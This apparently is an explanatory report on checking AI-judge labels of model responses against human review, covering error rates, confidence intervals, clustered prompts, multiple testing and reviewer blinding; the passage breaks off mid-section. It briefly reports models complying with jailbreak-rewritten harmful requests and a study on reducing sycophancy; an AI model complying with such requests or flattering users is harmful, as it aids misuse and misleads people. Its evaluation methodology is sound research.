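# Checking automatic labels of AI responses against human review: samples, agreement and uncertainty

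## What does an automatic label measure, and how can it be wrong?

A behavioural evaluation measures how often an AI model shows a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, deceiving or flattering the user, or helping with something harmful. The evaluators send the model a set of prompts, label each response as showing the behaviour or not, and report the share that shows it. There are often many thousands of responses, so most evaluators have a second AI model label them, and people read only a sample to check the labels. The reported percentage therefore depends on both the model under test and the labeller, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell how much each contributed.

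### From a prompt to a percentage

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), for example, describe a full pipeline for measuring compliance with harmful requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. It was built for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent eight models 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards (violent crime, hate, privacy and so on), both in their original form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. These techniques are wordings that get around a model's refusals.

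An automatic labeller then checked each response for a refusal, decoded any text in a cipher or odd format, and scored the content from 0 to 2 on two scales. The first measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry out the act. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either scale makes a response "violating"; for privacy and sexual content, only a 2 on the second scale does. The violation rate, the share of all responses that were violating, was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

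AI companies publish figures of this type. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the Astra model on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy.

The automatic labeller is usually called the judge. It can be a language model with written instructions, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a rule that searches for certain words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule with GPT-4, which was instructed to act as an impartial judge and rate each response from 1 (a refusal, or irrelevant) to 10 (a full answer that directly violates the guidelines). Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn such a rating into a yes-or-no label.

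People could in principle do all of this labelling themselves, but cost is an obstacle. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) call human evaluation at the scale of current safety testing prohibitively expensive. One of the attack methods they studied draws up to 10,000 responses to a single request. They obtained human labels for 6,642 responses, labelling 2,370 themselves and getting the other 4,272 through a commercial labelling service. To afford this, they skipped every response that their automatic judge had called safe. Model judges are much cheaper. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

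*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates two functions that evaluators tend to confuse. The true criterion is the decision an expert would reach about a response under the stated policy. The judge is a stand-in for that criterion, and often a poor one. Evaluators want to know about the criterion, but they observe only the judge. The share of responses that the judge flags (the raw rate) therefore estimates how often this judge flags responses from this model. How often the model truly shows the behaviour (the behavioural rate) is a different quantity, and in general the two are equal only if the judge makes no mistakes.

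### Comparing the judge with people

To learn how good the stand-in is, people label some of the same responses. Their label, after they have settled any disagreement among themselves, is the reference label. Setting it against the judge's label gives four counts. Suppose a set holds 10,000 responses, that 100 of them truly show the behaviour, and that people have somehow labelled all of them:

| | Behaviour present (reference label) | Behaviour absent (reference label) | Total |
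|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the epidemiologists' term for what this report calls the behavioural rate, the share of responses that truly show the behaviour. Here it is 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of those 100 that the judge flags, here 90, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of the other 9,900 that the judge does not flag, here 9,702, or 0.98. Precision is the share of flagged responses that truly show the behaviour, here only 90 of 288, or about 31%.

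Precision can be low even when a judge correctly labels 90% of the responses that show the behaviour and 98% of those that don't, because it also depends on how common the behaviour is. If half of the 10,000 responses had shown the behaviour, the same judge would have flagged 4,500 of them correctly and 100 of the others by mistake, for a precision of about 98%. Precision measured on one set of responses is therefore a poor guide to precision on another set where the behaviour is rarer or more common.

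Precision can be low in practice. Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 responses, all of which their automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed that 1,437 were harmful, a precision of about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful count.) Precision can be calculated from the top row of the table alone, but sensitivity also needs the bottom row. Nobody labelled the responses that the judge had passed, so we can't tell from these data how many harmful ones it missed.

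### What the errors do to the rate

The judge's flags come from two places: responses that show the behaviour and that it catches, and responses that don't show it and that it flags anyway. Adding them up gives

raw rate = behavioural rate × sensitivity + (1 − behavioural rate) × (1 − specificity).

Strictly, the left side is the raw rate expected on average. With the table's figures, 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, so a true rate of 1% shows up as about 2.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through a less accurate judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. With that judge, 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.33, so an evaluator would report a rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%.

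Both judges miss a tenth of the real cases. Nearly all of the inflation comes from harmless responses that are wrongly flagged, which is why rare behaviours are affected most. When a behaviour is rare, the judge can miss only a few cases, but it could wrongly flag thousands of harmless responses. The judge in the table misses 10 real cases and wrongly flags 198 harmless responses. A rate of 1.2%, like the one Anthropic published, is smaller than the 2% of harmless responses that this judge would flag.

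Lee and colleagues show that the judge with specificity 0.70 overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it, so it can make common behaviours look rarer than they are. At exactly 75%, its false positives and false negatives cancel out and the raw rate is correct. A raw rate that matches a human count therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are correct.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports error rates for the keyword rule and the GPT-4 judge, measured against the majority vote of three experts. Both missed 13.2% of the successful jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the other responses, and the keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2%. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% of the responses, and the published figures imply that about 38% of the responses in that sample were real jailbreaks. But if the true rate were 1% and the error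 rates stayed the same, the formula would give a raw rate of about 5.6% for GPT-4 and about 53% for the keyword rule.

When something is rarer still, hardly any judge is accurate enough to use without correction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the 0.01% is right and a judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.999, far better than any judge mentioned so far. It would flag about 0.11% of messages, eleven times the true rate, and about eleven of every twelve flags would be false.

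A little algebra turns the formula into a straight line:

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + J × behavioural rate,

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve this line for the behavioural rate, which is the basis of the usual correction. But the line is useful before any correction, for two reasons.

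As long as J is positive, the first term, 1 − specificity, is the minimum share of responses a judge will flag on average, even if the model never shows the behaviour. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled responses and found that it missed 16.4% of the violating ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates should produce raw rates between 37.9% and 83.6%, whatever the models do. The benchmark's overall rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold for the full set of responses. The 859 responses came from only 15 prompts and from a different group of models. Maple and colleagues also note that responses to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the rate under attack is also below 37.9%. They warn readers not to take the absolute rates as exact, and this mismatch is a stronger reason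 for caution than the error rates alone.

J also shrinks differences between rates. With the judge from the table, a behavioural rate of 2% is measured as 3.76% and a rate of 1% as 2.88%, so a developer who halved the behaviour from 2% to 1% would see the raw rate fall by less than a quarter.

Raw rates can differ even when two systems behave the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each comply with harmful requests 50% of the time, under a judge that labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The raw rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Someone who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference and wrongly conclude that the second system is less safe.

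### Three reasons to doubt a rate

Error by the judge is only one reason why a reported rate might mislead, and the remedy for it does nothing for the others.

Another problem is having too few responses. In the MLCommons benchmark, the lowest rate for plain prompts was 1.56%, for violent crimes. With 24 prompts and eight models, that is 3 responses out of 192. If two more responses had counted toward the rate, it would have been 2.6%. Even a perfect judge would not fix this problem. Collecting more responses reduces it but doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge from the table labeled a million responses instead of 10,000, the raw rate would settle closer to 2.9%, although the true rate is 1%.

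The remaining doubt is about what counts as the behaviour. Maple and colleagues sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates that other researchers had published for jailbreak attacks, which they attributed partly to the lack of a standard definition. In some studies, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. A response that gives some general background with warnings would probably pass as non-violating under the MLCommons standard, because it offers nothing actionable and doesn't endorse the act. On the five-level scale that Schwinn and colleagues gave their labellers, it could well be rated level 3, "partial compliance", which they count as harmful. Both labels would be correct under their own definitions, so a better judge would not make them agree.

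A written definition is necessary, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, and the resulting rate would still not measure safety. They also found a real case in a published jailbreak study, which had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts in that category. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine to answer.

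Experts also disagree when they share a guide. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses to people in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, it is unclear when a human label should be the standard. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the reference label were correct, so errors in that label affect both measures.

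### An example to work with

The table above has a reference label for every response, but evaluators who rely on a judge usually have reference labels for only a sample. In an invented example of the usual case, a judge flags 6,000 of 100,000 responses, a raw rate of 6%. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 flagged responses and confirm the behaviour in 150. They then read a random sample of 200 from the 94,000 unflagged responses and find the behaviour in 2.

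The reviewers sampled responses by the judge's label, so their counts describe the rows of the table. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns, so they can't be read directly from these counts. The 50 false flags inflate the 6% figure, while the 2 missed responses lower it. The unflagged group is more than fifteen times the size of the flagged one, so each unflagged response that the reviewers read represents many more responses, and each miss carries more weight than a false flag.

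## How uncertain is a rate counted from a limited number of responses?

Even if every label is correct, chance affects the measured rate. If a model shows a behaviour in 6% of its responses, one sample of 100 might contain 3 such responses and another might contain 9. An evaluator who has only one sample needs to allow for this variation.

### An interval for a count

Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range of rates computed from the sample. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and used the same method, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that people often misread this as a 95% probability that one particular range contains it. The share of ranges that actually contain the true rate is the method's coverage, and some "95%" methods have coverage well below 95%.

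Computing an interval for a percentage requires the counts behind it. With the Wilson method, one of several in use, 3 cases in 50 responses give an interval of 2.1% to 16.2%, and 6 in 100 give 2.8% to 12.5%. The judge in the invented example flagged 6,000 of 100,000 responses, which gives 5.85% to 6.15%. A report would show all three results as "6%". The interval for the 100,000 responses allows only for chance, and would be wider if it also allowed for the judge's errors.

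### Four ways to compute it

Write p for the observed rate, n for the number of responses, and z for 1.96, the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95%. The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is

p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended intervals of this type when most evaluations of language models had no error bars. They rest on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor fit when there are few observations or the rate is near zero. With 100 responses, the Wald interval extends below 0% when the count is 1, 2 or 3. In the invented example, reviewers found the behaviour in 2 of 200 unflagged responses, for which the formula gives −0.4% to 2.4%.

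The Wilson interval fixes this by changing the standard error. The Wald formula computes it from the observed rate, as if that were the truth. Wilson's method instead takes each candidate rate in turn, computes the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

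For 6 of 100, the interval is (0.0792 ± 0.0504) / 1.0384, or 2.8% to 12.5%. It extends further above 6% than below it because the rate has more room to be higher than lower. For the reviewers' 2 of 200, the interval is 0.3% to 3.6%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For 6 cases observed in 100 responses, its lower end is the rate at which 6 or more cases would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 6 or fewer would. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% but makes the interval wider.

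A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the counts gives a new distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that interval. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, effectively adds half a case and half a non-case to the counts. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which effectively adds one of each. For 6 cases in 100 responses, the uniform prior gives the same interval as Wilson's method to one decimal place.

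| Method | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.3% to 10.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 12.5% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.2% to 12.6% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys) | 2.5% to 11.9% | 0% to 2.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared interval methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 responses). At 100 responses, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson intervals and the Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained it close to 95% of the time even in small samples, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

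The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but many behavioural evaluations concern rates near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 contain no cases, and for each of these the Wald interval is 0% to 0%. Across all samples of 100 at this rate, the Wald interval's coverage is about 63%, compared with about 92% for Wilson and about 98% for Clopper–Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, but someone who mainly wants to avoid understating a rare harm has a decent reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

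*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports separate simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. Both papers advise against the ordinary bootstrap for small samples. The bootstrap resamples the observed responses many times and uses the spread of the resulting rates as the interval, so a sample with no cases again gives 0% to 0%. The choice of method hardly matters in large samples. For 6,000 cases in 100,000 responses, the Wald and Wilson intervals agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

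### When the count is zero

If none of 100 responses shows the behaviour, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, as a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate is r, the probability that none of the 100 responses shows it is (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is 2.95%. The two-sided intervals in the table leave only 2.5% in the upper tail, so the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper limits are slightly higher.

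By the rule of three, if n responses contain no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) To claim with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in less than 0.1% of responses, an evaluator needs about 3,000 responses with no cases. To claim that it occurs in less than 0.01%, the rate OpenAI estimated for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the evaluator needs about 30,000 responses with no cases.

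### Repeated samples of the same prompt

All of these formulas assume independent responses. Evaluators often break that assumption by sampling each prompt several times or writing several versions of one request. In the MLCommons benchmark, the 192 responses behind the lowest rate came from only 24 prompts, each given to eight models.

Take 20 prompts with five responses to each. If the model treats a given prompt the same way every time, the four extra responses add nothing and the sample is really 20. If two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than two responses to different prompts, the sample really is 100. Most cases lie in between, and the within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures where. It is the share of the variation in the labels that lies between prompts rather than within them. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the rate grows by a factor that survey statisticians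 call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With five responses per prompt (m = 5) and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between them, the design effect is 3, so the 100 responses are worth about 33 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 6% then runs from about 1.7% to 19.4%, instead of 2.8% to 12.5%. If none of the 100 responses has the label, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/33, or about 9%, instead of 3%. But when every label is the same, the data can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of responses. A count of 0 out of 20 prompts is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%.

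Models tend to be consistent in whether they refuse a given prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and different settings for how random the output is. A judge labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, so for most prompts all 20 responses had the same label. Consistency varied by subject. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A single ρ for a mixed set of prompts therefore averages over very different cases.

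Ignoring the correlation can make confidence intervals much too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When 100 problems each came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. These are mathematics scores, but prompts built from a few jailbreak templates have the same structure.

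Even a small correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that the project typically accounted for about 3% of the variation in results. But drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

One remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, which allows for correlation between responses to the same prompt without assuming a value for ρ. The calculation subtracts the overall rate from each label (1 or 0) and adds up the differences within each prompt. It then squares these totals, sums the squares over all prompts, takes the square root, and divides by the number of responses. If the 6 cases in 100 came from six different prompts, the cluster-robust standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, close to the 2.4 from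 the simple formula. If one prompt produced five of the cases and another produced the sixth, it is 4.9 points. The rate is 6% in both samples, but in the second it depends almost entirely on whether one prompt was included.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46% to 0.51%.

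The cluster bootstrap resamples whole prompts. The evaluator draws 20 prompts at random with replacement from the original 20, keeps all five responses to each, and computes the rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

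Neither remedy works well with few prompts. In the concentrated sample above, about 36% of the bootstrap draws would leave out the prompt that produced five of the six cases. Qiu found that cluster bootstrap intervals covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With tasks from only two software projects, coverage was 53%, and with one project it was zero because there was nothing to resample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results or a pilot and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for scores based on single attempts, but coverage fell as low as 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Measuring whether a jailbreak works at least once in many attempts uses the same kind of score.

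For a fixed number of responses, it is better to use more prompts than to sample each prompt repeatedly. If the correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, five responses to each of 20 prompts give about as much information as 33 independent responses. More samples from those 20 prompts could never raise that number above 40. One response to each of 100 different prompts gives 100 independent responses.

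### These prompts, or prompts like them

Whether differences between prompts count as uncertainty depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions that the test could have included. The same distinction applies to a behavioural rate.

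In the concentrated sample, one prompt always triggered the behaviour, another did so once in five tries, and the other 18 never did. For an evaluator who cares only about those 20 prompts, the standard error is about 1 point, because only the prompt with mixed results adds visible noise. For prompts like these in general, the standard error is 4.9 points. The smaller figure may suit an evaluator checking a fixed regression test before a release, but anyone describing how the model behaves needs the larger one.

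Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to compare ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The usual method averages the scores and calculates the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it treats the choice of questions as random when the questions are fixed. The usual intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can narrow them by running each question more times. NIST also warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

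Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model as an alternative. In its simplest form, it expresses the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a term for the AI model and a term for the question, and treats the question terms as random draws from a common distribution. Fitting it to all 22 AI models at once also shows how hard each question is. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

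It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions than those on the logic task, but varied less when a model answered the same question again. In a behavioural evaluation, large differences between prompts would suggest looking for the prompts that cause trouble, while inconsistent results on the same prompt would suggest sampling each prompt more often. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies a statistical model of this kind, with a separate term for each prompt, to repeated runs that include safety benchmarks.

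None of these methods makes the prompts representative. Miller assumes that the test questions are random draws from a hypothetical, unseen population of questions, but people usually write or select behavioural prompts on purpose. An interval for "prompts like these" is weak evidence about the prompts that users will send unless the evaluators sampled from real use.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know whether one model shows the behaviour less often than another. If both models received the same prompts, the evaluator should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose two models each answer the same 200 prompts once, and model A shows the behaviour in 20 responses (10%) and model B in 10 (5%). Their separate Wilson intervals, 6.6% to 14.9% and 2.7% to 9.0%, overlap. Treating the samples as unrelated gives a Wald interval for the difference of −0.1 to 10.1 percentage points,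 which just includes zero.

But suppose both models showed the behaviour on 9 of the prompts, only A on another 11, and only B on 1. McNemar's test uses only the 12 prompts where the models differed, because the others give no evidence about which is better. If the models were equally likely to show the behaviour, those 12 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact form of this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. For small samples, Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version, the mid-p test, together with the Bonett–Price interval. This is a Wald interval for paired data that adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement, and here it gives a difference of 1.4 to 8.5 points.

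Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired data. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price method had better coverage than the Bayesian one in the worst cases, controlled false positives better, and ran much faster.

Pairing two models' scores by question helps more when the same questions are difficult for both models. In Miller's illustration, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Even with pairing, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, and detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many.

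Repeated samples are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single rate. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, leaving mostly randomness in the responses, and averaging several responses per prompt reduces that randomness. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions when comparing pairs of real models. The evaluator still has to average within each prompt before testing, because 1,000 responses to 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent pairs.

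### Testing many behaviours at once

Evaluations usually test more than one behaviour. Suppose a developer checks 20 behaviours for a change between two versions of a model, using the usual 5% significance level, and nothing has changed. On average, one test will still come out significant, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 60 tests, chance alone produces about three false alarms (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026). Similarly, if a table contains twenty 95% intervals, on average one will miss the true value.

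The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with a 5% level and 20 tests, each p-value must be no larger than 0.25%. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it also misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is the chosen limit multiplied by the p-value's rank and divided by the number of tests. The last p-value that is no larger than its threshold counts as significant, as do all those ranked before it.

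*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of training models to flatter users less, applied this to all 166 of its tests with a limit of 5%. The 77 smallest p-values met the cut-off of 77/166 × 0.05, or about 0.023. A Bonferroni correction would have required p-values of about 0.0003 or less. The procedure allows for about four false results among the 77, but doesn't show which ones they are.

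Whether a result stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the correction covers. The sycophancy study applied one correction across all the comparisons it reported. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* corrected only its primary tests and left out secondary ones, which it called exploratory. Either choice is defensible if the evaluators state it, but choosing which tests to include after seeing the results defeats the purpose of the correction.

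Chance findings are a bigger problem when an AI system searches for behaviours on its own. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind treat a behaviour as a claim about frequency, for example that a model asked to summarize a famous novel writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time. They found that between 40% and 95% of the behaviours reported by existing search methods were false. They then spent half of the budget on searching and half on testing each candidate with new responses, and applied a correction that is valid however the behaviours are related. This lowered the false discovery rate to around their 10% target, but the searches found on average 36% fewer real behaviours for the same number of queries.

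Part of that loss arises because the evaluator has to set a maximum number of candidates in advance, and a higher maximum means that every candidate needs stronger evidence. Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, which corrects for the number of candidates actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it limits how much information from the results so far the search can use, and it stops testing a candidate once the evidence for it passes a preset level. In their experiments, DISCO found more real behaviours than the simpler correction, with the same limit on false ones.

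## When can human review serve as the standard?

Reviewers also make mistakes, which can look like the judge's mistakes or hide them. A few reviewer mistakes matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. In the invented example, reviewers found the behaviour in 2 of 200 unflagged responses. If they wrongly see it in 1% of the responses that don't show it, they would find about 2 cases even if the judge had missed none. Each reviewed response represents 470 of the 94,000 unflagged responses, so two such mistakes would add 940 false cases to the estimate.

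Human review can serve as the standard when several reviewers, working separately from the same written definition, mostly give the same labels, and when the evaluators know how often the reviewers disagree.

### How to run the review

Reviewers first need a written definition that covers borderline cases. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how people's expectations of a chatbot affect how they use it. They had a language model label each message to the chatbot as "collaborative" or "directive". Their instructions count a short acknowledgement followed by a command ("That was okay, try again") as directive, and a message that builds on the chatbot's last answer as collaborative. A definition of refusal would have to cover responses that decline the request but offer a safer alternative. The judge model should get the same definition as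 the reviewers, because otherwise their labels could differ simply because their definitions do.

Next, the reviewers do a trial round in which they separately label a few dozen responses, compare their labels, and rewrite the definition wherever they interpreted it differently. These responses should stay out of the final sample because the reviewers used them to revise the definition, so they would agree on them more often than on new ones.

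In the main round, at least two reviewers label each response without talking to each other, and nobody can change a label after submitting it. The evaluators use these first labels to calculate how often the reviewers agree, because labels given after a discussion would mainly show how well the reviewers compromise.

The reviewers wait until then to go through their disagreements, a step known as adjudication. Some are slips, such as missing a sentence at the end of a long response, and the reviewer corrects the label at once. Others come from a gap in the definition. After closing the gap, the reviewers recheck every similar response, including those they had labelled the same way. A third person can decide any disagreement that remains after discussion. For rare behaviours, double-checking only the positives, such as the 2 cases among the 200 unflagged responses, can remove cases but can't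 add ones that both reviewers missed.

Some cases will remain uncertain. The evaluators should list them with the original labels and the reasons for each, because how they count these cases can change the rate.

### Hiding the judge's label

Nobody involved in the review should know how the judge labelled a response until adjudication is over. A reviewer who sees the label "harmful" next to a fluent explanation will probably ask whether that label is defensible, and for a borderline response it usually is. This pull towards a first answer, which psychologists call anchoring, makes the judge appear more accurate, especially on the difficult cases that the review is supposed to test.

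To hide the label from reviewers, the evaluators should shuffle the flagged and unflagged samples together. If the reviewers in the invented example received the 200 flagged responses in one batch and the 200 unflagged ones in another, they would soon work out which batch was which. If the evaluation compares models, reviewers also shouldn't know which model wrote a response.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected reviewers' opinions before and after showing them the automatic labels. *RITE* tests whether AI agents doing e-commerce tasks can recover when a software tool returns a plausible but wrong value. A language model judged whether the agent's final answer solved the task, and a second automatic label recorded whether the agent had noticed the problem and acted on it. Six people recruited at a university each reviewed 50 of 100 agent runs, so every run had three reviewers.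 They first answered the same two questions on their own, and the interface locked their answers. It then showed them the automatic labels and the reasons for them, and the reviewers marked each label "agree", "disagree" or "unsure".

In 76 of 100 runs, the reviewers' blind majority agreed with the judge about whether the agent solved the task. After seeing the judge's label, reviewers approved it in 252 of 300 individual answers (84%). In 87 of the 100 runs, the blind majority agreed with the judge about whether the agent noticed the problem. Reviewers approved that label in 267 of 300 answers (89%) after seeing it.

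These percentages are hard to compare because the first of each pair is about majorities and the second is about individuals. For the first question, though, the published figures allow a fairer comparison. All three reviewers agreed with each other in 80 runs, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind labels (69% to 83%) matched the judge. Approval after the reveal was above that range, although reviewers could then also answer "unsure". So in at least a few cases, and perhaps several dozen, a reviewer approved a label that they hadn't given themselves.

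Anchoring may not explain all of this, since the judge's explanation may sometimes have pointed to a real flaw that the reviewer had missed. The data can't separate the two causes. Zhang and colleagues use the blind labels as their main evidence and don't treat the later approval as independent evidence of accuracy.

The blind labels also showed that the judge was much stricter than the reviewers. The reviewers' majority counted 89 of the 100 answers as solving the task, while the judge counted 69. The judge's instructions required evidence for every claim material to the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reviewers sometimes accepted answers that were only broadly responsive. If so, much of the 20-point gap comes from how each defined solving the task, and a trial round could have caught the difference. The reviewers also worked fast. The recruitment post described a task of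 about 50 minutes, which leaves about a minute per run to read the agent's full record and complete both stages. It isn't obvious that their majority was a better standard than the judge's labels.

### What disagreement does to the check

Morabito and colleagues checked their message classifier on 100 messages, which three people labelled using the same definitions. The three had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.506, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If they used the two labels about equally often, any two of them agreed on about 75% of the messages, and about 37 of the 100 majority labels were decided by two votes to one.

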